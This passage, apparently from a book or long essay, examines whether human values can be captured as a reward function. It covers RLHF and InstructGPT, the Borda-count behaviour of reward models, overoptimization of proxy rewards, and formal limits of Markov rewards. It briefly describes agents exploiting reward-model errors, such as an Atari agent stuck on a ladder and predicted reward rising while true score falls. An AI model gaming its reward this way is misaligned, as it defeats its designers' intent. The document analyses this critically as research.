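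The reasons given for separating the reward from the behaviour are mostly practical. Users don't have to give feedback on every action or work out which action led to a good result, and engineers can use better RL algorithms as they appear. Anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimizing for. These are good reasons to use a reward, but they don't imply that a person's values are a reward function.

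Leike and colleagues argue that a suitable reward must exist. Their example uses the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as the user wants. The agent receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to that set, so an optimal agent will behave as the user wants. This works for almost any goal, but only because the set already fully specifies what the user wants. The reward also depends on the whole history, unlike the Markov rewards of standard RL. Leike and colleagues call the example trivial. For them, the real question is whether a reward model can learn such a reward from a reasonable amount of data.

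They set aside the "preference payload", their term for whose preferences an agent should follow and how to trade off the preferences of different users. They considered one agent serving one user, and said that, given enough feedback, their approach would work with any ethical paradigm and any user preferences.

### Language models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was a modest first step towards applying this method to language models. RL on human comparisons taught a model to continue text in a given style with very little data, but the models trained to summarize were essentially "smart copiers". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters comparing two summaries agreed with each other about 71% of the time. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with a rater nearly as often, about 70% of the time, while always picking the longer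 summary matched a rater's choice only 57% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method to instructions of all kinds. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a test of how well they recognized harmful outputs. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the researchers used to fine-tune GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The researchers trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used RL to train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

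The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This figure measures how often two raters agree, not the share of raters who prefer a given answer. Two raters would agree on about 73% of pairs if raters were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, or if about 84% of raters favoured the same answer on every pair. Only in the first case are there pairs where neither answer satisfies a clear majority.

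Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model to particular groups of people "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, so the researchers' preferences also influenced the model. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

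### What a rater's choice measures

A rater's choice between two answers depends on several things, including the instructions, and a single score can't separate them. When Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, they asked raters to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright", and human feedback worked much better than simulated feedback based on the true reward. The raters had no personal stake in the robot's posture. Similarly, InstructGPT often hedges when a question has a fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims and the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

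Raters also had to guess what the customer wanted, because they didn't write the prompts and couldn't see where the answer would appear or what the customer needed it for.

Raters weigh different standards against each other, and the weights can change. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritize helpfulness when producing the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A rater who followed both sets of instructions perfectly could rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

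A reward learned from comparisons can also favour behaviour for what it usually leads to. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the robots in the 2017 experiments did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was higher for any behaviour that usually came before a success. This makes learning faster, but it confuses means with ends, and the same confusion kept an Atari agent at the top of a ladder.

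Raters may also like being agreed with. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that if a reward model prefers a revised answer only because it gives in to the user's objection, training on that reward teaches the language model to give in. The paper proposes scoring answers on whether they change only in response to new evidence or arguments. Its argument is about how reward models should work. Measuring how much of a rater's approval comes from agreement would take a separate study.

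### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity, the standard they were applying, the day of the week or a passing mistake. The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so it has to combine these contexts into one score. They proved that it does so by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they win against the others.

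Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that wins every head-to-head vote. B loses to A but beats C unanimously. Adding up each answer's vote shares gives A 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and C only 0.4, so the reward model scores B highest. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same case as a vote among five people on their favourite colour, in which red wins although three of the five prefer blue.

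The reason lies in the loss. At its minimum, the number of wins that the model predicts for each option equals the number it actually had. An option's predicted wins go up with its score, so the option with the most wins must have the highest score. In this example, the best fit gives C a score of 0, A about 1.24 and B about 1.55:

| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
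| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The totals match, but the model's predictions are wrong for every pair. No set of scores could match all three shares, because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow A to beat B while B does better than A against C.

If the designers drop C and collect only comparisons between A and B, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4, and the reward model scores A about 0.4 higher than B, even though nobody's preference between the two has changed. The reward model's ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the designers included. In RLHF, these are usually samples from an earlier version of the language model.

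Choosing B may be reasonable. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last, so a group choosing a restaurant might well settle on B. But the designers never chose this rule and may not know they are using it. The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% who like A claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 0.8 and C's rises to 1.0, so A wins with 1.2. Users with a stake in the outcome have more reason to lie than paid contractors do.

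Comparisons also omit how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the users are well off and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of the feedback is against it however much the poorer students gain, so the model learns to leave it out.

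Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons like these, however many there are. Numerical ratings would be enough if people rated their own utility accurately. But a rule that responds to the strength of preferences would also give more influence to people with extreme ones, which the researchers think could be quite dangerous. They also show that when hidden context affects all answers in the same random way, the reward model does rank the answers by average utility. Carelessness is closer to this case than deep disagreement is.

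Their theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give any score to any answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Other work limits the theorem's scope. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites one result that RLHF does follow majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison, and another that changing the weights in the Bradley–Terry loss can make RLHF follow them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that the analogy with voting is imperfect because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce endlessly many answers and changes as it learns.

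The same paper argues that every method of learning from preferences implies some rule for collective decisions. If so, Leike and colleagues' claim to be agnostic about ethics holds at most for their case of one agent and one user. With 40 raters, the designers either choose a voting rule or end up with the one their loss function implies.

### Optimizing an imperfect reward model

Even if all raters shared one exact reward function, the reward model would learn it imperfectly, and RL would push the policy toward outputs that exploit the errors. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which a new agent trained on a finished reward model that received no further feedback. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score fell sharply. Leike and colleagues call this problem possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling.

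Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 comparisons by marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against a proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

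One way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it likes best. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the system from its original behaviour by a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the KL divergence. For n = 1,000, d is about 2.4. The gold score followed the formula

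$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, it peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and by d = 5 the whole gain has gone. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where its predictions held. RL followed a slightly different curve that also rose and then fell.

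Noise in the proxy explains part of this. If a proxy score is the gold score plus an equal amount of random noise, an answer that the proxy puts 2 points above average is really only 1 point above average. With noise alone, more optimization would still help, only less than it seems to, but the gold score actually fell. A likely reason is that the reward model is systematically wrong about unusual answers, since, as Leike and colleagues note, models usually predict well only on inputs like those in their training data.

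Larger proxies and more data both improved the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original behaviour, like the one Ouyang and colleagues used, had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

They couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

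$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

In their theoretical model, each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a bell curve. Comparisons give no information about answers that nobody compared, so a system can do no better than pick the best compared answer, and M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, so going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by about a quarter. Beyond a KL divergence of about log M, further optimization has no information left to use and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

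Real answers resemble each other, so real reward models can generalize between similar answers, which this theoretical model excludes. The formula still explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. As in the 2022 study, a reward model supplied the preferences. Both studies therefore assume a single true reward and measure only the damage from learning it imperfectly. They do not cover cases where raters disagree about what is good.

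### The defence of RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. Raters also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on standard tests, and it usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful.

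Most of this evidence comes from raters like those who trained the model, so it mainly shows that RLHF gives raters what they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues also tested raters who had produced no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but they came from the same two hiring platforms. The truthfulness tests are more independent.

The method also needs little computing power. RL training for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% as much as GPT-3's original training. Leike and colleagues thought this kind of efficiency mattered for safety too, because developers have less reason to build unaligned systems if aligning them takes few extra resources. For researchers who want to improve current systems and learn from the results, a working method with known faults may be more useful than a correct theory that nobody can apply.

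Defenders can add that the developers of RLHF never claimed it captured all human values. Leike and colleagues left the question of whose preferences to follow outside their scope, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that no system can be aligned to everyone's preferences at once. This answers the charge that they confused a reward model with a theory of value. It is less helpful to users who were not raters, because when a company deploys a single model to millions of people, the preferences of 40 contractors and a few researchers affect the responses they all get.

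### Reward models that allow for disagreement

Many researchers have tried to keep the reward model without the single score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides these methods into two kinds. Some use information about the raters to learn a reward for each person or group, and others replace each score with a distribution of possible scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal, distributional preference learning, is an early example of the latter. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a spread σ, and predicts that raters choose A over B with probability

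$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Comparisons can reveal the spread because an answer that some people love and others hate will sometimes lose to poor answers and sometimes beat excellent ones. A single pair can't show this pattern. If 73% of raters choose A, the data fit a gap of 0.61 with a combined spread of 1, or a gap of 6.1 with a combined spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* deals with this ambiguity by adding rough labels of each answer's quality.

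Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, so the standard was a hidden context. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer higher.

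| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, low-end score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows describe the same model, which estimates a probability for each of several possible scores. Ranking answers by their average score did not help, but ranking them by their 1st-percentile score did, because it penalizes answers that do very badly by one of the two standards. This was a sensible choice for harmful requests. In the Pell Grant example, the result would depend on whose loss was larger, so the designers would still be making a decision about values. The test covered only the reward models' rankings, not chatbots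 trained with those models.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human scores frequently form clusters or opposite poles instead of varying slightly around an average. Its model can predict a score distribution with several peaks, and it did so more often for answers on which people disagreed more. Such a model could represent 73% of people liking an answer and 27% rejecting it, a split that a single mean and spread would not show.

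Personalized methods need to know who made each comparison. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of shared reward functions and a set of weights for each rater. If the shared functions captured brevity and warmth, one person's reward might be 80% brevity and 20% warmth, and another's the reverse. The resulting models are candidates for a jury that represents different people. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), a preliminary study, found that separate reward models for groups of workers matched each group's choices better, but it didn't test what a language model trained with them would write.

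It is hard to tell how well personalization works. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls evaluating individual preferences an open challenge and tests reward models on pairs of answers, one that follows a particular user's list of requirements and one that violates it. The list gives the model much more information than a record of choices would, because it includes some of the user's reasons.

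When one system serves everyone, someone still has to combine the personalized rewards. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a framework in which a group's influence on the model is proportional to its size. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which found that preferences about AI behaviour are subjective and depend on context. The paper also warns that even methods designed for diversity can reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

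Personalized and distributional models use the Bradley–Terry model or something close to it and learn mostly from the same kind of data. They may show how much Ruth and Tom differ in the answers they want, but not why. Other researchers train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, which removes a step but still relies on the raters' choices.

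## Goals that no reward function can express

Inverse reinforcement learning, assistance games and reward models all try to find a person's reward function. So far the obstacles have been too little evidence, wrong assumptions about the person, and raters who disagree. But all three methods also assume that a correct reward function exists. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed this assumption as the "reward hypothesis": any goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a number that the agent receives over time. If some human goals are exceptions, these methods cannot find a reward function that expresses them, however much data they have.

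### Two hypotheses about reward

The reward hypothesis is easily confused with the claim in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021), which proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximizing a reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that minimizes its hunger needs perception to spot nuts, memory to find them again and some cunning to stop other squirrels from stealing them. The reward can be very simple. An agent that receives 1 for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a pebble-collecting company.

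"Reward is enough" cites AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero also discovered new opening sequences in Go. The paper acknowledges that such games are far narrower than the natural world.

Silver and colleagues' claim is about which abilities a reward can produce, while the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent. Someone could accept the claim and reject the hypothesis, since an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could be very intelligent without caring about anything people value. But Silver and colleagues also say that one number can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and an aversion to risk. They add that if a human gives the feedback, it can even represent fuzzy goals of the kind "I'll know it when I see it".

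Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is one particular way of behaving, the hypothesis is true, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. For any policy that picks one definite action in each state, the designer can give the agent +1 when it takes that action and −1 otherwise. This reward is nearly the same as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation of Nadia, which gave her 1 for whatever she did. It is just as uninformative, because the designer must already know the right action in every state to write it down.

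### A designer, a learner and a cat

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study richer kinds of goal. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximizes whatever reward she gives him. They ask which tasks Alice can't express as a reward.

Naming the best policy is often too crude a description of a task, because Alice may also care about how Bob falls short. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire, an agent that never leaves the start and an agent that walks into the fire both miss the goal, but walking into the fire is much worse. Abel and colleagues therefore let Alice describe a task in any of three ways:

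- a set of acceptable policies, which are equally good and better than all the others;
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- an ordering of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that Bob might go through. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

A designer can specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. A reward function captures the task if the returns from the start state rank the policies or trajectories as the designer wants. Abel and colleagues prove that for each of these three kinds of task, there are some tasks in some environments that no Markov reward function captures.

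Two states and two actions are enough to show why. Suppose Bob feeds Alice's cat every morning and every evening, and gives it a small or a large meal each time. The state is just the time of day. If m is the reward for Bob's usual morning choice and e the reward for his usual evening choice, his return from the first morning is

$$V = m + \gamma e + \gamma^2 m + \gamma^3 e + \dots = \frac{m + \gamma e}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

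Alice doesn't mind how Bob feeds the cat as long as it doesn't get two large meals a day. Three of his four routines are acceptable, and she wants them to earn the same return. "Small, small" and "small, large" differ only in the evening, so Alice must give the same reward for a small evening meal as for a large one. "Small, small" and "large, small" differ only in the morning, so the same is true of the morning meals. Bob's return is then the same whatever he does, so two large meals a day, the only unacceptable routine, is also optimal.

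Alice can get closer if she allows the acceptable routines to differ in value, provided each beats the bad one. She could pay 1 for a small meal and 0 for a large one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are:

| Morning, evening | Alice's view | Bob's return |
|---|---|---|
| Small, small | Acceptable | 10 |
| Small, large | Acceptable | 5.3 |
| Large, small | Acceptable | 4.7 |
| Large, large | Bad | 0 |

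The bad routine now comes last, but Bob has a strong reason to give the cat only small meals. Alice never asked for a thin cat.

Even this compromise fails if Alice wants the cat to have exactly one large meal a day. The two good routines together contain each meal once in the morning and once in the evening, and so do the two bad ones, so both pairs have the same total return. If each good routine returns 7, the bad ones average 7, and at least one of them returns as much as the routines Alice wants, or more. Abel and colleagues show that no reward function can express a task of this form even if Alice may also choose the discount factor or change where each action leads.

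A reward function also cannot express a preference about what an agent would do in a state it never reaches. Alice may care what Bob would do in such a state, but the return counts only what happens.

### How often rewards fail

A designer can compute whether a suitable reward function exists for a given environment and task. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, where the weight on each state and action is how often the policy is expected to reach it, with later visits discounted. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality, and linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. When the task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single state. The computing time grows only polynomially with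 the size of the problem, as long as rewards can take any numerical value. If the rewards must come from a short fixed list, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

The procedure also works for several environments at once, but there may be no single reward that captures a task in all of them, even if each environment has a reward that does. Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice has to know exactly which environment Bob will be in. This weakens the old argument for learning a reward instead of a policy, that a reward would carry over to new conditions.

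The researchers also measured how often a task has no suitable reward. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions, and ran their procedure on each set. In nearly all the settings they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one decreased as the acceptable policies became less alike. In a separate test, an agent crossed a grid where it slipped 35% of the time, and the researchers wanted it to take either of two very cautious routes. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it came close to one of these routes but did not quite match it. With a reward from their procedure, it did.

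The random tasks show that the cat example is not an isolated case. But people don't choose their goals at random, so the share measured on those tasks doesn't estimate how many human goals a reward function would fail to express.

### The price of a longer memory

The state Bob sees in the evening doesn't include what the cat had for breakfast. If Alice adds this, she can give him a reward of 1 for every dinner that differs in size from breakfast, and he will serve exactly one large meal a day. Defenders of the reward hypothesis can argue that a reward function could express any goal that depends on the past if the state included the relevant history.

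Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how far this reply goes. Suppose someone's preferences between gambles on histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so that every history h has a utility u(h). Then let the reward for a step t after the history h be the change in utility that the step brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here h·t is the history h followed by t. These rewards sum to the utility of the whole history because the intermediate terms cancel, so the hypothesis holds trivially.

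This reward is hard to use because it depends on everything that has happened. If the cat gets one of two possible meals twice a day, a year of feeding has about 10²²⁰ possible histories. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward, and Abel and colleagues doubt that it is a reasonable target for learning. In practice, the designer replaces the history with a short summary such as "breakfast was large", and has to know what to include, as with Ruth's promise to Tom. The construction also starts from the utility of every history, so it can't help anyone still trying to find out what a person values.

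### The exact conditions

If the reward must be Markov, there is a precise answer to which goals it can represent. Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a set of preferences between gambles on histories. They let the discount factor γ(t) depend on the step t, which covers tasks that end as well as tasks that go on forever. A Markov reward then exists if and only if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. They state it as indifference between two gambles, but it is easier to read in terms of utilities. If A and B are two possible continuations, then for every step t that might come before them,

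$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. An earlier step may weaken a preference between two continuations, or remove it, but can't reverse it. For the cat, a large dinner is better after a small breakfast, which is possible only if a large dinner is better considered alone. A small dinner is better after a large breakfast, which is possible only if a small dinner is better considered alone. Both can't be true.

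Much of ordinary morality depends on the past in the same way. Ruth's promise on Tuesday reverses the ranking of the concert and the boxes on Saturday. Apologies, thanks and punishments are right or wrong because of what came before them.

If γ(t) must always be 1, so that rewards simply add up, preferences must meet an even stricter condition, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. They warn people who use inverse reinforcement learning that a reward function may describe an agent badly if the agent's preferences don't satisfy additivity.

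The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that people can pursue a goal badly, so irrational behaviour does not show that the goals themselves break the axioms. The reply is fair, but it relies on distinguishing a reward from the planner that pursues it, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem behaviour alone can't separate the two.

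Some deliberate, carefully stated goals break the axioms as well. Suppose a delivery firm wants to be as fast as possible while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above, and compares three plans:

| Plan | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 10 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

A is better than B because B breaks the safety limit. Suppose the firm tosses a coin and uses C if it lands heads. If it uses A on tails, the average speed is 2 and the average safety is 0.5. If it uses B on tails, the average speed is 5 and the average safety is 0, which is within the limit, so B is now the better choice. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

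Bowling and colleagues give an example of this kind and conclude that such goals don't always fit their notion of a goal. Regulators do set limits on averages, and a firm that obeys them is pursuing a goal that the axioms exclude, though one could fault the goal for letting the firm make up for dangerous deliveries by adding safe ones.

### Fairness, caution and freedom

The axioms are hard to check against a real task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead examines three familiar classes of goal. It treats a task as a ranking of all policies, because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy and the reward therefore also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

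In a multi-objective task, an agent has several reward functions and a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can rank policies as the rule does only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. For example, suppose a machine can give one apple a day to either Ruth or Tom, and fairness means doing as well as possible for whoever does worse, so each should get half the apples. No weighted sum makes this even split better than every other division. If one person has more weight, that person gets every apple. If the weights are equal, all divisions are equally good, including one in which Tom gets nothing.

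By the same theorem, no reward function can express the goal of putting safety strictly before speed, meeting as many of several targets as possible, or improving one objective only after another has reached a threshold. The only exceptions are cases where the rule makes no difference, for instance because every policy already meets the threshold. Skalse and Abate note that their result is analogous to Harsanyi's theorem, in which social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. In RL, the restriction to a weighted sum limits the kinds of fairness that a reward can express.

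In a risk-sensitive task, a reliable result is better than a gamble with a higher average. Most people, for example, would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2,000,000. Economists represent this preference with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the money increases. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot do the same by replacing a Markov reward with another whose return is a curved function of the original return, if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. Under that condition, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already won, and a Markov reward has no record of that.

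This seems to contradict Silver and colleagues, who listed aversion to risk among the things a single number can represent, but both can be right. Silver and colleagues let the environment, which emits the reward, depend on the whole history, so a reward could arrive at the end and depend on the total. Bowling and colleagues likewise say that adding information to the state lets a reward express their own example of a risk-averse goal.

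The last class is new. Skalse and Abate call these tasks "modal" because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. One example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. The agent doesn't have to go back, but it must not go anywhere it couldn't return from. In any one environment, a designer can write a suitable reward by listing the places with no way back. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. People care about many such things. A person may value being free to leave a job or a country without ever intending to leave, and a reward that counts only departures would miss this.

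Skalse and Abate also say that specialized RL algorithms already solve some tasks in all three classes, so the limit applies to single Markov rewards, not to what machines can learn. Most of these algorithms still maximize numbers, but they use several of them or combine them differently. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent would lose by following the closest available reward instead of the true goal. In the fairness example, the loss could be all of Tom's apples, but in other cases it may be too small to matter.

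### Options that share no scale

In all these examples, Alice or the firm has a definite ranking that the reward can't reproduce, but some people may not have a ranking. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call the reward hypothesis a dogma, though they think it has served the field well. They point out that anyone who writes down a reward function accepts the completeness axiom, and so assumes that any two goods can be compared. Their examples of goods that may be incomparable are happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and eating breakfast.

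The philosopher Ruth Chang is well known for defending an argument that two options can be neither equally good nor one better than the other. Suppose Ines is choosing between life as a village schoolteacher and life as a ship's engineer. She has thought hard about both, and neither seems better to her. If the two lives were equally good, adding €200 a year to the teacher's salary would make teaching better than engineering, because she prefers teaching with the raise to teaching without it. But Ines is as undecided with the raise as she was before. So the two lives were not equal, and since neither was better, she has no ranking of them.

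Ines has no preference between teaching (A) and engineering (B), and she prefers teaching with a raise (A+) to A. If each option had one number, u(A) would equal u(B) and u(A+) would be greater than u(A), so u(A+) would be greater than u(B). But she doesn't prefer A+ to B, so no assignment of one number to each option can represent her preferences.

Some critics of the argument say that one life is better and Ines just can't tell which. John Broome has argued that "better than" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is for a man with some hair left. Chang herself concludes that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The disagreement matters less for someone building a reward model, because on each of these views the model could not learn a number from what Ines can say.

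If someone fits a reward model anyway, its predictions will be wrong. Suppose people like Ines choose A+ over A 99 times in 100, and split evenly between A and B. In the Bradley–Terry model, A+ then scores about 4.6 above A, and A scores the same as B, so the model predicts that 99% will choose A+ over B. If the raise hardly affects the choice between teaching and the sea, the true share will still be near 50%. Adding data on A+ and B would improve this prediction, but the model would then underestimate how reliably people prefer a higher salary to a lower one.

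Forced choices can't reveal a missing preference, so in the experiment reported in *Are Preferences Complete?* (2006), Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure sum for a small cost. Someone who prefers one option, or finds them equally good, has no reason to pay for a delay. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete. The experiment is suggestive, though some people may pay for a delay because they expect to think more clearly later. It also tested only choices about money, and preferences over careers or countries, which differ in many more ways, are probably less complete.

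### Several rewards instead of one

If Ines has no exchange rate between security and adventure, a designer could represent her preferences with a separate score for each, though not with a single number. Suppose teaching scores 6 for security and 2 for adventure, engineering scores 2 and 6, and the raise adds 0.1 to the security of teaching. If Ines prefers one option to another exactly when it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, she prefers teaching with the raise (A+) to teaching without it (A) and ranks neither against engineering (B).

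*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies to Silver and colleagues by making the general case for vector rewards, which score each objective separately. Some good compromises do not maximize any weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose one policy scores 10 on one objective and 0 on another, a second policy scores the reverse, and a balanced policy scores 4 on both. For any weights that add up to 1, the balanced policy scores 4 and the better of the two extreme policies scores at least 5. An agent that maximizes the weighted sum will therefore never choose the balanced policy, even if everyone would prefer it.

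Silver and colleagues called multi-objective learning a special case, and argued that a solution to the general problem of maximizing one reward would cover it. Vamplew and colleagues reply that maximizing one reward is the special case, since a single reward is a vector of length one. They also argue that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change, because it doesn't need to relearn what each action leads to.

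Vamplew and colleagues also argue that scoring each objective separately makes an AI system easier to oversee. A self-driving car has to weigh travel time, energy, and harm to passengers, pedestrians and animals, and its engineers are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers. With separate scores, other people can inspect and change the trade-offs, and the car can explain an accident by more than "this action had the highest reward". It can also detect a trade-off unlike any it has encountered. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh animal safety against production. The system could shut down safely or ask a person what to do.

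Critics of treating human values as a reward function also cite psychology research that people's moral intuitions rest on several incommensurable values, which differ between political parties, and that people across cultures share about ten basic life goals to varying degrees. They cite neuroscience too. Some brain regions seem to represent the value of different goods on something like a common scale, but the relative values change with circumstances, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal. This last finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single reward function could produce the same pattern if the state included hunger. The research on moral values is more relevant, though disagreement between people doesn't show that any one person lacks a common scale for their own values.

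Most of these points count against the reward hypothesis more than against the claim that reward is enough for intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues concede that one reward may be enough for abilities such as imitation and the basic use of language. They also accept that an agent with several objectives still needs some rule, such as a utility function, for making trade-offs when it acts. Vector rewards make the trade-off visible and let someone other than the engineer decide it, but they don't remove it, and they don't help with a value that nobody thought to include.

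### Can an agent afford incomplete preferences?

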